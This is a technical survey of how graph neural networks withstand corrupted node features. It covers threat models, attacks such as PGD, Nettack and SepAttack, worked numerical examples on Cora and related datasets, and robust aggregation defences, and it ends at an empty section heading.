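# Robustness of graph neural networks to corrupted node features: defences and how they are compared

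## Node features, graph neural networks and feature attacks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which consist of nodes, the edges that link them and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. The network computes a vector for every node by repeatedly combining the node's own vector with those of its neighbours, then uses the results to make predictions. GNNs recommend products, predict the properties of molecules and sort documents by subject. In a feature attack, an attacker changes node features, but not edges, in order to change predicted labels. Because each prediction draws on many nodes, corrupting the features of one node can change the label predicted for another. Researchers have proposed defences that replace the average over neighbours with a more robust one, give suspicious neighbours less weight, limit the size of the network's weights, or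 average predictions over added noise. Judging these defences requires knowing how a corrupted feature travels through the network and what the attacker may do.

### Node classification on Cora

Most research on feature attacks concerns node classification. The network receives a graph, the features of all its nodes and the labels of a few, and predicts the remaining labels. The most familiar test case is Cora, a citation network. Its 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and its 5,429 edges are citations, with direction ignored. Each paper has 1,433 features, one for each word of a fixed vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 otherwise. The label is the paper's topic, one of seven.

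Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which remains the usual undefended baseline. On Cora, a citation network, they trained it with the labels of only 20 papers per topic, 140 in all, tuned it on another 500 and tested it on 1,000. It labelled 81.5% of the test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for a network that used the same features but not the citations. The gap was about as large on CiteSeer (70.3% against 46.5%) and smaller on PubMed (79.0% against 71.4%), which are also citation networks. Using the citations improves accuracy substantially, but it also allows corruption to spread between papers.

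### One layer, and one added word

A GCN layer computes

H′ = φ(ÂHW).

H is a matrix with one row per node, holding the vectors that enter the layer. In the first layer these are the node features, usually written X. H′ holds the vectors that come out. W is a matrix of learned weights that mixes the entries within each node's vector. The function φ acts on each number separately and is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer replaces φ with a softmax, which converts scores into class probabilities.

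The matrix Â is used for aggregation, the step that combines the vectors of a neighbourhood into one. Every node first gets a link to itself. The entry of Â for two linked nodes u and v is then 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ is the number of links at node u, including the self-link. The entry for unlinked nodes is zero. Each node receives a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, with smaller weights for nodes that have more links.

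Suppose four papers form a chain, a–b–c–d, their only feature is whether a certain word occurs in them, and W is 1 in both layers. Counting self-links, a and d have two links each, and b and c have three. The weight of a or d on itself is 1/2, the weight between a and b (or c and d) is 1/√6 ≈ 0.408, and the weights of b and c on themselves and each other are all 1/3. The word occurs only in c and d until an attacker adds it to a.

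| Paper | Feature, before → after | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.500 | 0.136 → 0.553 |
| b | 0 → 0 | 0.333 → 0.742 | 0.358 → 0.699 |
| c | 1 → 1 | 0.742 → 0.742 | 0.729 → 0.865 |
| d | 1 → 1 | 0.908 → 0.908 | 0.757 → 0.757 |

In the first layer, a's value changes by 0.5 and b's by 0.408, while c's stays the same because c has no link to a. In the second layer, c averages over b, so its value changes by 0.408 × 0.333 = 0.136. Suppose c's final value is its score for one topic, and its score for a rival topic is 0.8. The attack then changes c's label, although it altered no words in c or its neighbour b. Paper d is three steps from a, so its value does not change, but a third layer would change it by 0.056.

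In a real GCN, the weights can enlarge or shrink the change and ReLU can block part of it, but it still spreads at most K steps in a network with K layers. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers, and two is the common choice.

This sharing of information could help either the attacker or the defender. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, one of the first studies of such attacks, noted that a prediction based on many nodes might be more stable than one based on a single node, but that manipulating one node might also affect many others. The number of neighbours seems to matter a lot. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports that feature attacks on undefended networks had an average success rate of 94.85% against nodes with few links and 11.92% against nodes with many. This fits the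 arithmetic above, in which each neighbour's share shrinks as the number of links grows.

### Homophily and the benchmark datasets

Averaging over neighbours works because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a label is called homophily. In the doctoral thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) measures it as the fraction of edges whose two ends share a label. If a and b in the chain belonged to one topic and c and d to another, the fraction would be 2/3.

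Homophily also determines how much a GNN can rely on the edges when node features are corrupted. In *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026) trained GCNs on PubMed with true and corrupted features. Accuracy was 88.9% with the true features and still 76.2% when random noise replaced them, because the citations alone carry much information about a paper's topic. Shuffling the true features among the papers did more harm than noise, reducing accuracy to 47.4%. On three small graphs where linked nodes mostly have different labels, a network that ignored the edges did at least as well as the GNN, so results from citation networks may not carry over to such graphs.

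The datasets that recur in work on feature attacks are these:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Feature type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | binary words |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | binary words |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | continuous word weights |
| CS | 18,333 | 81,894 | 6,805 | 15 | keywords of an author's papers |
| ogbn-arxiv (part) | 31,971 | 71,669 | 128 | 40 | continuous averaged word vectors |

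The sizes of the first three graphs come from Kipf and Welling. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) gives the sizes of CS, a network of co-authors in computer science, and ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of computer science papers. The full ogbn-arxiv graph has about 169,000 nodes, so the paper's figures are for a much smaller version.

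Papers differ in how they treat the features of the same dataset. Zügner and colleagues treated the features of Cora-ML, a different extract of the Cora data with 2,810 papers, as binary, while Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) list them as continuous in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and their co-authors normalised the features of all their datasets so that an attacker could change them by any amount. An attack on Cora can therefore mean adding and deleting words, or making small changes to thousands of decimals that no longer correspond to any text.

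### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. For feature attacks, four choices define the threat model.

**Which nodes are corrupted.** Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target, the node whose label the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, whose features the attacker can edit. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker cannot edit the target and has to change other nodes instead, as when the word added to node a affected node c. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) studies influencer attacks that corrupt a limited number of nodes. Other studies corrupt a random subset of nodes, or all of them. These two settings usually go with an untargeted attack, which the review *Adversarial Attacks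 and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) defines as one that aims at poor performance over the whole test set.

The choice of which nodes to corrupt affects how well a defence works. A defence that gives less weight to neighbours with unusual features can help when a few neighbours are corrupt. It is likely to be much less useful when the target's own features are false, or when every node is corrupt, leaving no clean neighbours for comparison.

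In an evasion attack, the attacker corrupts the data after training, when the network's weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the network trains on data the attacker has already corrupted. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate how the corruption will affect training. The distinction is less clear on a graph like Cora than in image recognition, because the features of the test papers are already present during training. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion, though the more common assumption, is unrealistic in this setting, and they retrained the network on the corrupted graph. Many later experiments on features still use evasion.

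Feature attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. Adding random noise requires no knowledge. A white-box attacker has the trained weights and can compute how each feature affects each prediction. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) assumes an attacker between these two, who knows the graph, the features and the labels but nothing about the network. This attacker trains a substitute network and attacks it, hoping the same changes will also harm the original network's predictions. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to defeat it.

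An attack's budget limits how much it can change the features. For binary features, the natural budget is a number of flips, from 0 to 1 or back. For continuous features, it is a norm, which measures the total size of the change. Mafi and colleagues write the attack as X + ΔX and, for continuous features, bound the Frobenius norm of ΔX, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Each flip changes one entry by 1, so 100 flips have a Frobenius norm of 10. The same norm also allows very different attacks if the features do not have to stay binary. Cora's feature matrix has about 3.9 million entries, and an attacker with a norm of 10 could shift every one of them by 0.005.

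Studies that bound the attack with a norm also differ in which norm they use. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and their co-authors bound the largest change at any single node, so every node can change by ε at the same time. Over Cora's 2,708 nodes, this allows a total change with a Frobenius norm of up to 52ε. Comparing two defences by their "budget" therefore requires checking which of these quantities each number refers to.

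Zügner and colleagues added a condition to the limit on the number of flips, because even a few flips can look absurd. The attacker may delete any word from a paper, but may add one only if it has occurred often enough elsewhere alongside the words the paper already contains. Few later budgets for continuous features include a similar rule, although a small norm does not by itself make a change plausible.

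### Clean and attacked accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that the network labels correctly before the attack, and attacked accuracy is the share afterwards. Abbahaddou and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 79.2% for an ordinary GCN on Cora. Adding random noise to the features reduced accuracy to 68.4% at a noise scale of 0.5 and to 41.7% at a scale of 1.0.

Both numbers are necessary because a network that ignored the features would lose no accuracy under a feature attack. Label propagation, an old method that only spreads the known labels along the edges, is likewise unaffected by feature attacks. Kipf and Welling list its accuracy on Cora as 68.0%. The GCN was about level with this under the milder noise and far below it under the stronger noise. Under the stronger noise, the GCN was also less accurate than label propagation on CiteSeer (38.2% against 45.3%) and,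 narrowly, on PubMed (60.1% against 63.0%). These figures come from separate papers, so small differences between them should not carry much weight. Label propagation is still a useful baseline, because if a defence is less accurate than this under attack, it would have been better to discard the features.

Papers also differ in which nodes they use to measure accuracy. Evaluations of Nettack, an attack devised by Zügner and colleagues, usually target 40 nodes that the network labels correctly before the attack: the ten it is most confident about, the ten it is least confident about and twenty chosen at random. Attacked accuracy is then the share of those 40 that the network still labels correctly after the attack. This measure starts near 100%, so it is not comparable with accuracy on the whole test set.

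### Why most defences were built for edges

Most research in this field studies structural attacks, which change edges and leave features alone. Abbahaddou and colleagues found "far less work" on features in 2024, and the imbalance has persisted. *GJDNet* (2026), a defence, reports its main robustness results under added and deleted edges. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) attacks only edges, on the grounds that a fraudster can invent transactions more easily than alter a customer's age.

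*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* gives a different reason for concentrating on structure. Its feature versions of five known attacks ranked in much the same order as the structural versions, so it leaves a closer study of features to later work. But it ran those feature attacks only against undefended networks, and the similar rankings are weak evidence that a defence against one kind of attack will stop the other. One reason for doubt is that several structural defences decide which edges to trust by checking whether the two ends have similar features. This check is sound under a structural attack, which leaves the features clean, but not under a feature attack, where the attacker controls the features being compared.

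## How random, gradient-based and closed-form feature attacks work

Attacks on a GNN are also used to measure its robustness. If a network keeps 70% accuracy under one attack, its accuracy under the worst attack with the same budget is at most 70% and may be much lower. High accuracy under attack can therefore mean that the defence is good or that the attack is weak. To tell which, readers need to know how the attack chooses its changes and how large they are.

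### Noise on every node, or on some

The simplest feature attack adds random noise, without any search. The tester draws an independent number from a standard normal distribution for every feature of every node, multiplies it by a scale ψ and adds it to the feature. Abbahaddou and colleagues did this after training, with scales of 0.5 and 1.0. Every node receives noise, so no neighbourhood is clean, but the noisy features still contain information about the true ones.

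A variant replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with random numbers. The budget is the share of nodes chosen, with no limit on how much the features of each one change. If the share is 10%, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that a node with four neighbours, about the average on Cora, has had its own features or a neighbour's replaced.

Features replaced with standard normal noise are easy to spot. A Cora paper that contains 18 words of the vocabulary has a feature vector of norm √18 ≈ 4.2, while a vector of 1,433 standard normal numbers has a norm of about 38. Replacement noise is therefore a better test of whether a defence can cope with outliers than of whether it can resist an attacker who keeps the corrupted features inconspicuous. The results also depend on when the noise is added. In the PubMed experiment of Navarro and colleagues, the network trained on the noise and could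 learn to rely on citations instead, which it could not do if the noise were added only after training.

Both kinds of noise are reasonable models of faulty sensors or missing data, and a defence that fails against them is probably not worth pursuing. Withstanding them is weak evidence of robustness against an adversary, because random noise rarely changes features in the ways that affect a network most.

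### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for those changes. With a budget that limits the Frobenius norm of the perturbation ΔX to δ, it works as follows:

1. Start with a small random ΔX.
2. Compute the gradient G of the network's loss with respect to every feature of every node. G is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.
3. Replace ΔX with ΔX + αG/‖G‖, a step of length α in that direction.
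4. If the norm of ΔX now exceeds δ, shrink the whole matrix until its norm is δ. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Mafi and colleagues took 40 steps of length α = 2δ/40 from each of five random starting points. For δ = 10, each step has length 0.5, and the 40 steps together could cover twice the radius of the budget. Mafi and colleagues also ran the fast gradient method, which uses the whole budget in one step.

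Projected gradient descent (PGD) requires the model's trained weights. It produces fractional values, so an attacker who must keep features binary has to round them. It is a much more demanding test than random noise, but it can miss the worst perturbation because it follows gradients from only a few starting points. It can also fail when the defence makes the gradients uninformative, a problem that adaptive attacks try to get around.

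Abbahaddou and colleagues ran PGD and noise against the same undefended GCNs, with these attacked accuracies:

| Dataset | Noise, scale 0.5 | Noise, scale 1.0 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 68.4% | 41.7% | 54.1% |
| CiteSeer | 57.8% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| PubMed | 68.3% | 60.1% | 66.1% |
| CS | 85.3% | 69.9% | 71.3% |
| ogbn-arxiv (part) | 68.2% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

The stronger noise did more damage than PGD on all five datasets. With the same budget, a gradient-based attack should do at least as much damage as random noise, so the noise probably had a far larger budget. The paper gives PGD's budget as a "perturbation rate" of 15%, which does not translate directly into a norm, so the columns cannot be put on a common scale. On ogbn-arxiv, all three attacks left an undefended network with nearly the same accuracy, so results on that dataset are of little use for telling a good defence from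 none.

### Nettack's greedy search

Nettack attacks one target node at a time. Zügner and colleagues designed it for binary features, where the only possible change is a flip and gradients can be misleading. It first trains a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The surrogate's scores are Â²XW, where W is a single weight matrix, so Nettack can calculate the effect of any flip on them exactly.

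Let t be the target, c its correct class and c′ the rival class with the highest score. Adding word i to node u raises the rival's lead by

[Â²]ₜᵤ (Wᵢ꜀′ − Wᵢ꜀).

Nettack scores the addition of a word to node u by multiplying the influence of u on the target after two rounds of aggregation by how much more the word counts towards the rival class than towards the correct one. Deleting a word has the opposite effect, so the sign of the score is reversed. Nettack calculates this score for every allowed flip, makes the flip with the highest score and repeats until it has used up the budget.

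In the chain of papers a–b–c–d from the previous section, suppose paper c is the target and a certain word counts 2 points more towards the rival topic. Adding the word to c raises the rival's lead by 0.78, while adding it to d, b or a raises the lead by 0.68, 0.44 or 0.27 respectively. A direct attack would change c, and an influencer attack would start with d.

When Nettack checked which words belong together, the words it changed most often in papers on neural networks included "probabilistic" and "bayesian". Without this check, they included "david", which occurred in none of those papers.

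Nettack is known mainly for the damage it does by changing edges. When Zügner and colleagues allowed as many changes to edges and features as the target had neighbours, plus two, the share of correctly labelled targets on Cora-ML fell from 90% to 1%. Changing only edges moved the surrogate's scores further than changing only features, so a network that withstands Nettack's feature flips has withstood the weaker of its two kinds of change. The flips are also chosen to fool an undefended linear network, so a defence can survive them simply by responding to different words.

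Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, still used gradients for binary features, but averaged them at several points on the way from 0 to 1. Later papers call this method IG-Attack. Suppose part of a network computes ReLU(x − 0.5) from a binary feature x. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient attack would ignore the feature, although flipping it to 1 raises the output by 0.5. With many points, the average gradient is close to 0.5, the true change. With three points (1/3, 2/3 and 1), it is 0.67.

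Wu and colleagues remarked that changing features alone generally failed to change a target's class, whichever of the attacks they used.

### A formula for the worst case

PGD, Nettack and IG-Attack all search for a harmful perturbation, but Mafi and colleagues showed that for a GCN without ReLU, a formula gives the worst perturbation directly.

Without ReLU, replacing X with X + ΔX changes the scores of an L-layer GCN by exactly Â^L ΔX W, where W is the product of the weight matrices of all the layers. The attacker's problem is then to

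maximise ‖Â^L ΔX W‖ subject to ‖ΔX‖_F ≤ δ.

The norm being maximised is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The limit on the attacker is the familiar Frobenius norm. For a connected graph, the solution is

ΔX* = δ v w₁ᵀ, with vᵢ = √(dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ).

As before, dᵢ is the number of links node i has. The top singular vector of W, w₁, is the combination of features that the weights amplify most. They amplify it by a factor σ₁, so the largest possible change in the scores has norm δσ₁.

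The matrix ΔX* has rank one, so the features of all nodes move in the same direction, w₁. The distance each node's features move is proportional to the square root of its number of links. Since v depends only on the graph and w₁ only on the weights, Mafi and colleagues call the result a separation principle and the attack SepAttack.

They prove it by expanding ΔX in the eigenvectors of Â. A shorter argument gives the same answer in three steps.

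The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and the spectral norm of ΔX is at most its Frobenius norm. The change in the scores therefore cannot exceed ‖Â‖^L δσ₁.

Second, ‖Â‖ = 1. If every node j has the value √dⱼ, node i receives √dⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ) = 1/√dᵢ over each of its dᵢ links, which adds up to √dᵢ, its original value. These values therefore form an all-positive eigenvector of Â with eigenvalue 1. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix without negative entries cannot have an eigenvalue larger than the one belonging to an all-positive eigenvector, so aggregation cannot increase the norm of any set of values. The upper bound is therefore δσ₁ for any number of layers.

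Third, ΔX* reaches the bound. Aggregation leaves v unchanged and the weights stretch w₁ by σ₁, so the change in the scores has norm δσ₁.

### A star with seven leaves

In a star-shaped graph with seven leaves, the central node links to every leaf and the leaves have no links to each other. Counting self-links, the centre has eight links and each leaf has two, so the attack should move the centre's features √(8/2) = 2 times as far as a leaf's. With a budget of δ = √11 ≈ 3.32, the centre's features move by 2 and each leaf's by 1, because 2² + 7 × 1² = 11.

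In each layer, the centre gives weight 1/8 to its own value and 1/4 to each leaf's, and so receives 2/8 + 7/4 = 2. A leaf gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to the centre, and receives 1/2 + 2/4 = 1. The perturbation passes through aggregation intact. Other ways of spending the same budget lose some of their force:

| How the attacker spends a norm of 3.32 | Change at the centre | Change at the leaves | Norm left after two layers |
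|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to √dᵢ | 2 | 1 | 3.32 |
| Equally on all nodes | 1.17 | 1.17 | 3.18 |
| All on the centre | 3.32 | 0 | 2.03 |
| Equally, but reversed on three leaves | 1.17 | 1.17 on four, −1.17 on three | 1.31 |

Perturbing all nodes equally, instead of matching the size of each node's perturbation to its degree, reduces the attack's effect by only 4%. Perturbing some nodes in the opposite direction reduces it by 60%, because aggregation averages the opposing changes away.

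The feature direction works similarly. Suppose there are two features and two topics. One unit of the first feature raises the score of topic A by 2 and lowers that of topic B by 2, while one unit of the second raises both scores by 1. The weights amplify the first feature by √8 ≈ 2.83 and the second by √2 ≈ 1.41, so w₁ consists of the first feature alone. The attack adds 2 to this feature at the centre and 1 at each leaf. This changes the centre's scores by +4 for A and −4 for B, and each leaf's by +2 and −2.

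### Why the largest change is not always the most harmful

The theorem is about how much the scores change, and a large change may alter few labels. In the star, the attack pushes all nodes towards topic A, so nodes that belong to A keep their correct labels. A better attack would push those nodes towards B. If one unit of the second feature raised both scores by 3 instead of 1, the formula would select that feature, because the weights would amplify it more than the first. The attack would then raise both scores equally and change no labels.

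A similar problem arises without the assumption that the graph is connected. If the graph has several separate pieces, the attacker can reach the same maximum by spending the whole budget on one piece, even one with only two nodes.

Mafi and colleagues state that the maximum for the linear network is an upper bound for the real network, which has ReLUs, but this is not true in general. A counterexample is a node with no neighbours and one feature x, two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. The output is |x|, so changing x from 0 to 1 changes it by 1. Without ReLU the output is x − x = 0 for every x, so the formula gives a maximum change of 0. The theorem therefore provides a good candidate for the worst attack on a real GCN, but a network that withstands this attack may still fail against others with the same budget.

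### How the formula performs on real GCNs

Mafi and colleagues tested two versions of SepAttack on ordinary two-layer GCNs with ReLU. Because ReLU treats increases and decreases differently, the version that attacks the whole graph tries both ΔX* and −ΔX* and keeps the more damaging one.

The targeted version flips binary features, with the usual 40 targets and five runs per dataset. These are the shares of attacks that changed the label when the attacker could make five flips on the target itself:

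| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | Time per target on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 23.0% | 19.5% | 5 ms |
| Nettack | 19.5% | 10.5% | 352 ms |
| IG-Attack | 13.0% | 6.0% | 154 s |

SepAttack also ranked first with smaller budgets and when it could change only the target's neighbours. It was about 70 times as fast as Nettack on Cora and 35 times as fast on CiteSeer.

The lead in success rate is harder to interpret than the lead in speed. Forty targets and five runs make 200 attacks, so 23.0% against 19.5% is 46 successes against 39. The two attacks also rank flips by the same quantity, since the targeted formula multiplies a node's influence on the target by a word's contribution to the rival's lead, which is Nettack's score. Any real advantage must therefore come from another difference, perhaps using the attacked network's weights instead of a surrogate's, or omitting Nettack's check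 on which words belong together. IG-Attack may have been at a disadvantage because it averaged gradients over only three points, whereas Wu and colleagues increased the number of points for targets near the boundary between classes until the results were stable.

All three success rates are low. Without any defence, more than three quarters of targets kept their labels after five flips, so a defence tested this way can show only a small improvement.

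The version that attacks the whole graph changes every feature of every node by a small decimal, even where the original features are binary. With a total norm of 10, the attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended GCNs by these numbers of percentage points:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Random direction | One gradient step | SepAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6% | 0.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
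| CiteSeer | 74.6% | 0.0 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.5% | 0.1 | 50.0 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | 86.1% | 0.0 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage than the closed-form attack on all four datasets, and a single gradient step did more on two of them. This would be expected if the formula is weaker because it pushes every node the same way, while PGD can push each node towards a wrong class. The PubMed result is also consistent with this explanation, since SepAttack left an accuracy of 42.4%, about what a network would get by assigning nearly every paper to the largest of the three classes, which contains about 40% of the papers.

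Mafi and colleagues also replaced each part of the formula separately. With the right distances but a random feature direction, the attack had almost no effect on any dataset. With the right direction but random distances and signs, it did 1.5 points of damage on Cora and 11.2 on Cora-ML. Moving every node equally far in the right direction did only 3 to 10 points less damage than the full formula. As in the star, most of the damage comes from moving all nodes together along w₁, and the exact dependence on degree adds less. On PubMed, adding the same amount to every feature of every node did slightly more damage than SepAttack at the largest budget, and it requires no knowledge of the weights.

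SepAttack caused 6.5 to 11.9 points more misclassification than the best gradient attack on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three small graphs of web pages whose linked nodes mostly have different labels. PGD's results varied widely between runs on Texas and Wisconsin, which suggests that its search often got stuck. The theorem does not explain SepAttack's advantage, because its proof uses a symmetric aggregation matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 1, and the paper reports 2.23 to 2.30 for these graphs. The experiment probably kept the direction of the hyperlinks, which would make the matrix asymmetric.

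### Transfer to other networks

Mafi and colleagues computed perturbations on a substitute network, a GCN, and applied them to four other networks to test how well the attacks transfer. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, GraphSAGE treats a node's own vector separately from its neighbours', APPNP makes predictions and then spreads them along the edges, and JKNet combines the outputs of several layers.

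SepAttack transferred almost perfectly on the two datasets with continuous features. The other networks lost 97.5% to 101.6% as much accuracy as the GCN on Cora-ML, and 99.5% to 103.8% as much on PubMed. On the datasets with binary features, the range is 21% to 69% in the paper's text, but the averages in its table run from 20% (APPNP on CiteSeer) to 73% (JKNet on Cora). PGD transferred better on these datasets, at 64% to 92%.

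Mafi and colleagues attribute the difference to w₁, which they think networks share when the features are continuous but not when they are binary. PGD and the single gradient step also transferred almost perfectly, so this is not a special property of the formula. The near-perfect transfer may partly reflect how severe the attacks were on those two datasets. If an attack makes every network put most papers in the same class, the losses will be similar whatever the architecture.

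With binary features, a perturbation computed on an undefended GCN can lose half or more of its effect on an undefended network with a different architecture. If a defended network does well against a transferred attack, part of its apparent robustness may therefore come from the change of architecture rather than the defence.

### How large the budgets really are

Independent noise of scale ψ in D dimensions has a norm of about ψ√D. On Cora, which has 1,433 features and 2,708 nodes, noise of scale 0.5 therefore has a norm of about 19 at each node and 985 over the whole graph. SepAttack used a whole-graph budget of 10, which the noise would match at a scale of about 0.005. The same scale also gives different norms on datasets with different numbers of features. At 0.5, the norm per node is about 5.7 on ogbn-arxiv, which has 128 features, and 41 on CS, which has 6,805.

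Comparing 985 with 10 is fair only if the two studies scaled the features alike, which is uncertain. Abbahaddou and colleagues normalised theirs but do not specify how. Mafi and colleagues describe Cora's features as binary and mention no rescaling. Normalising often means dividing each Cora paper's features by their sum. A paper with 18 words then has a feature vector of norm 0.24 instead of 4.2, so a perturbation of the same norm is 18 times as large relative to the features.

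The effect of SepAttack's budget could depend heavily on how the features are scaled. For a Cora paper with four neighbours, a budget of 10 allows a change of norm 0.19, which is 5% of the norm of the paper's raw features but about 80% of the norm of its normalised ones. When Mafi and colleagues tested a training method derived from their theorem, the same budget reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora to 16.0%, compared with 65.4% in the experiment above. The two experiments used different training sets, but clean accuracy was almost identical, and a difference in scaling is one possible explanation for the gap.

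The comparison within Mafi and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because both perturbations used the same network, features and norm. On Cora, a random perturbation of norm 10 lowered accuracy by 0.0 points, while SepAttack lowered it by 17.2. The random perturbation also had rank one, with a random direction and random distances, so it was not quite the usual independent noise, but it failed for the same reason.

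Independent noise spreads over all 1,433 dimensions, and its typical size along any single direction is only ψ, whatever the number of dimensions. Noise with ψ = 0.5 has a total norm of about 19 but moves a node by only about 0.5 along w₁, the most sensitive direction. Aggregation then averages the noise of different nodes. If every node has four neighbours and their neighbourhoods do not overlap, the movement shrinks to 0.22 after one layer and 0.15 after two. SepAttack moves the same node by 0.19 along w₁, and aggregation does not reduce this movement. The noise therefore has almost 100 times the norm but moves a typical node about as far along w₁, and it often pushes neighbouring nodes in opposite directions.

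A targeted attack that flips five features of one paper has a norm of only √5 ≈ 2.2, less than a quarter of SepAttack's budget for the whole graph, but it changes that paper about 12 times as much as the whole-graph attack changes a typical paper. Accuracy under noise of scale 0.5, a total norm of 10 and five flips per target are different measurements, so a defence that scores well on one may do badly on the others.

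## Robust aggregation: what robust statistics proves and for which attacks

Suppose a paper and its four neighbours have the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10 for some feature, and an attacker put the 10 there. The mean of the five is 2.8, far above every clean value, while the median is 1.0. If the attacker replaces the 10 with 1,000, the mean rises to 200.8 and the median stays at 1.0. Robust aggregation replaces a GNN's average over the neighbourhood with an estimate that behaves more like a median. Robust statistics, the study of estimates from contaminated data, provides theorems about how many corrupted inputs such an estimate tolerates. These theorems cover only some feature attacks, and almost all the experiments on robust aggregation used structural attacks.

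### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For an estimate t of n inputs X, it is

ε* = min { m/n : sup ‖t(X) − t(X̃)‖ = ∞ },

where X̃ ranges over all datasets that differ from X in at most m inputs. One corrupted input can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. The median's is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 3/5 for five inputs and tends to 1/2. No estimate that shifts along with its data can do better in the limit.

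A GNN aggregates vectors, and there are several ways to generalise the median to them. The dimension-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. The medoid is the input with the smallest total distance to the others. In the example, the total distance is 9.2 for each 1.0, 9.3 for the 1.1, 9.5 for the 0.9 and 36.0 for the 10, so the medoid is 1.0. All three have the same breakdown point as the median.

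The medoid is awkward inside a neural network. It throws away every input but one, and during training the gradient reaches only that input.

### The Soft Medoid and the Soft Median

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replaced the medoid's all-or-nothing choice with a weighted average. Their Soft Medoid takes three steps:

1. For each input xᵢ, add up its distances to all the inputs: Dᵢ = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖.
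2. Convert these totals into weights that sum to 1: sᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(−Dₖ/T).
3. Return Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ.

The temperature T controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. As T approaches 0, the result approaches the medoid, and as T grows without limit it approaches the mean.

In a GCN the inputs are the neighbours' vectors after multiplication by W, and they already have unequal weights aᵢ, the entries of Â. The weighted version therefore uses Dᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖, multiplies each sᵢ by aᵢ and rescales the products to have the same sum as the original weights. At a very high temperature, this reduces to the ordinary GCN.

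The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of inputs, which is 2,016 distances for a neighbourhood of 64. The Soft Median, from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), needs only 64. This method computes the dimension-wise median x̄ of the neighbourhood, then each input's distance from it, cᵢ = ‖x̄ − xᵢ‖, and weights the inputs in proportion to exp(−cᵢ/(T√d)), where d is the number of dimensions.

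For the five values above, the two estimates are:

| Temperature | Soft Medoid | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.67 |
| Infinite (the mean) | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The same temperature evidently has different effects in the Soft Medoid and the Soft Median. In experiments on small graphs, values between 0.2 and 1 worked well for the Soft Medoid, and the best value for the Soft Median was usually 0.2 or 0.5.

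### The theorem and its proof

Both papers prove that their estimate has a breakdown point of ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n at every finite temperature. This holds even at T = 100, where both results in the table are close to the mean. If the outlier moves from 10 to 1,000, the Soft Medoid at T = 100 returns to 1.00 and the Soft Median to 1.01.

To see why, suppose that all C clean inputs lie at zero and all P corrupted inputs lie together at distance p. The distances from a corrupted input to all the other inputs sum to Cp, and those from a clean input sum to Pp. The Soft Medoid therefore gives a corrupted input exp(−(C − P)p/T) times the weight of a clean one. If clean inputs are in the majority, this ratio shrinks exponentially as p grows, while the distance grows only linearly, so the corrupted inputs' effect on the estimate tends to zero. If C = P, the ratio is always 1 and the estimate is p/2, so the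 attacker can make it arbitrarily large by increasing p.

The proof for the Soft Median is similar. If fewer than half the inputs are corrupt, each entry of x̄ stays within the range of the clean values. An outlier that moves to infinity therefore also moves away from x̄, and its weight shrinks towards zero faster than its distance grows.

For the weighted version, the total weight of the corrupted inputs must be less than that of the clean ones.

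### What a breakdown point leaves open

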